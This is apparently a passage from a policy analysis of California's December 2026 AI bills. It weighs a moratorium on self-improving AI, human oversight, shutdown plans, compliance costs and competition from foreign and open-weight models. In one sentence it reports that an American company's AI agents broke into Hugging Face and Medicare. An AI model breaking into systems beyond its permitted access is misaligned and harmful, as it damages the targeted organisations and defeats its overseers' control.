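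On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The bills would also strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The proposal responds to a danger that AISI described in its November letter, but legislators will find that danger hard to define. Most software engineers at AI companies now use AI to write code, some of which helps to build the next model. Banning all such help would stop ordinary work, but banning only research "without human involvement" might let one employee approve thousands of decisions a day.

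An institute could propose a test based on what people do, such as whether a named researcher chooses each experiment and can explain why. The institute would need staff inside the company to check. It should also state what evidence would end the moratorium, because otherwise a temporary ban may last indefinitely or lapse only because the statute set an end date. Companies could still move the work to another state or country, so a moratorium in California alone would mainly allow time to reach a wider agreement.

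### Cost, innovation, concentration and foreign competition

Most of these measures have a small direct cost compared with what frontier developers spend. A $100 million compliance bill would be 1% of the minimum AI spending that put a company in FRONTIER's top tier. Delay can hurt developers more than these costs. If open-weight models are as close behind closed ones in other skills as they are in hacking, a two-month review would use up roughly a third to a half of a closed model's lead. Regulators can shorten the wait by starting their tests during development, which also gives the developer more time to fix any problems they find.

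Critics also argue that rules written now will lock in methods that soon become obsolete, and that patients will die if a model that would have helped their doctors is delayed. Both are real harms, but disclosure and incident reporting avoid most of them because developers can still choose their methods and release on schedule. The argument is stronger against licensing, and a licensing body should have to publish how long its reviews take and what its reviewers find. If it goes years without finding a serious problem, legislators should consider a lighter system.

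Fixed compliance costs also favour large companies, since £10 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in £5 billion and 20% for one that takes in £50 million. California's revenue threshold and FRONTIER's tiers reduce this problem by putting the heaviest duties on the largest developers. But a revenue threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model, particularly as training gets cheaper. A better rule might exempt small companies from paperwork but still require them to report incidents and submit their most capable models to an institute for free testing.

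The hardest objection is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later, from companies that Western institutes know less about. Governments can partly address this by applying the same rules to every model sold in their market, as the EU does. Domestic rules can also prevent domestic accidents. An American company's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, and supervising those agents better would not have required any change in China.

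This reply doesn't work for open-weight models. Narayan conceded in October that their spread makes it "impossible to be an isolated island". Rules for developers can make such models rarer or safer only if the countries that produce them take part. Meanwhile, hospitals and power companies have to prepare for attackers who use models that no Western regulator approved.
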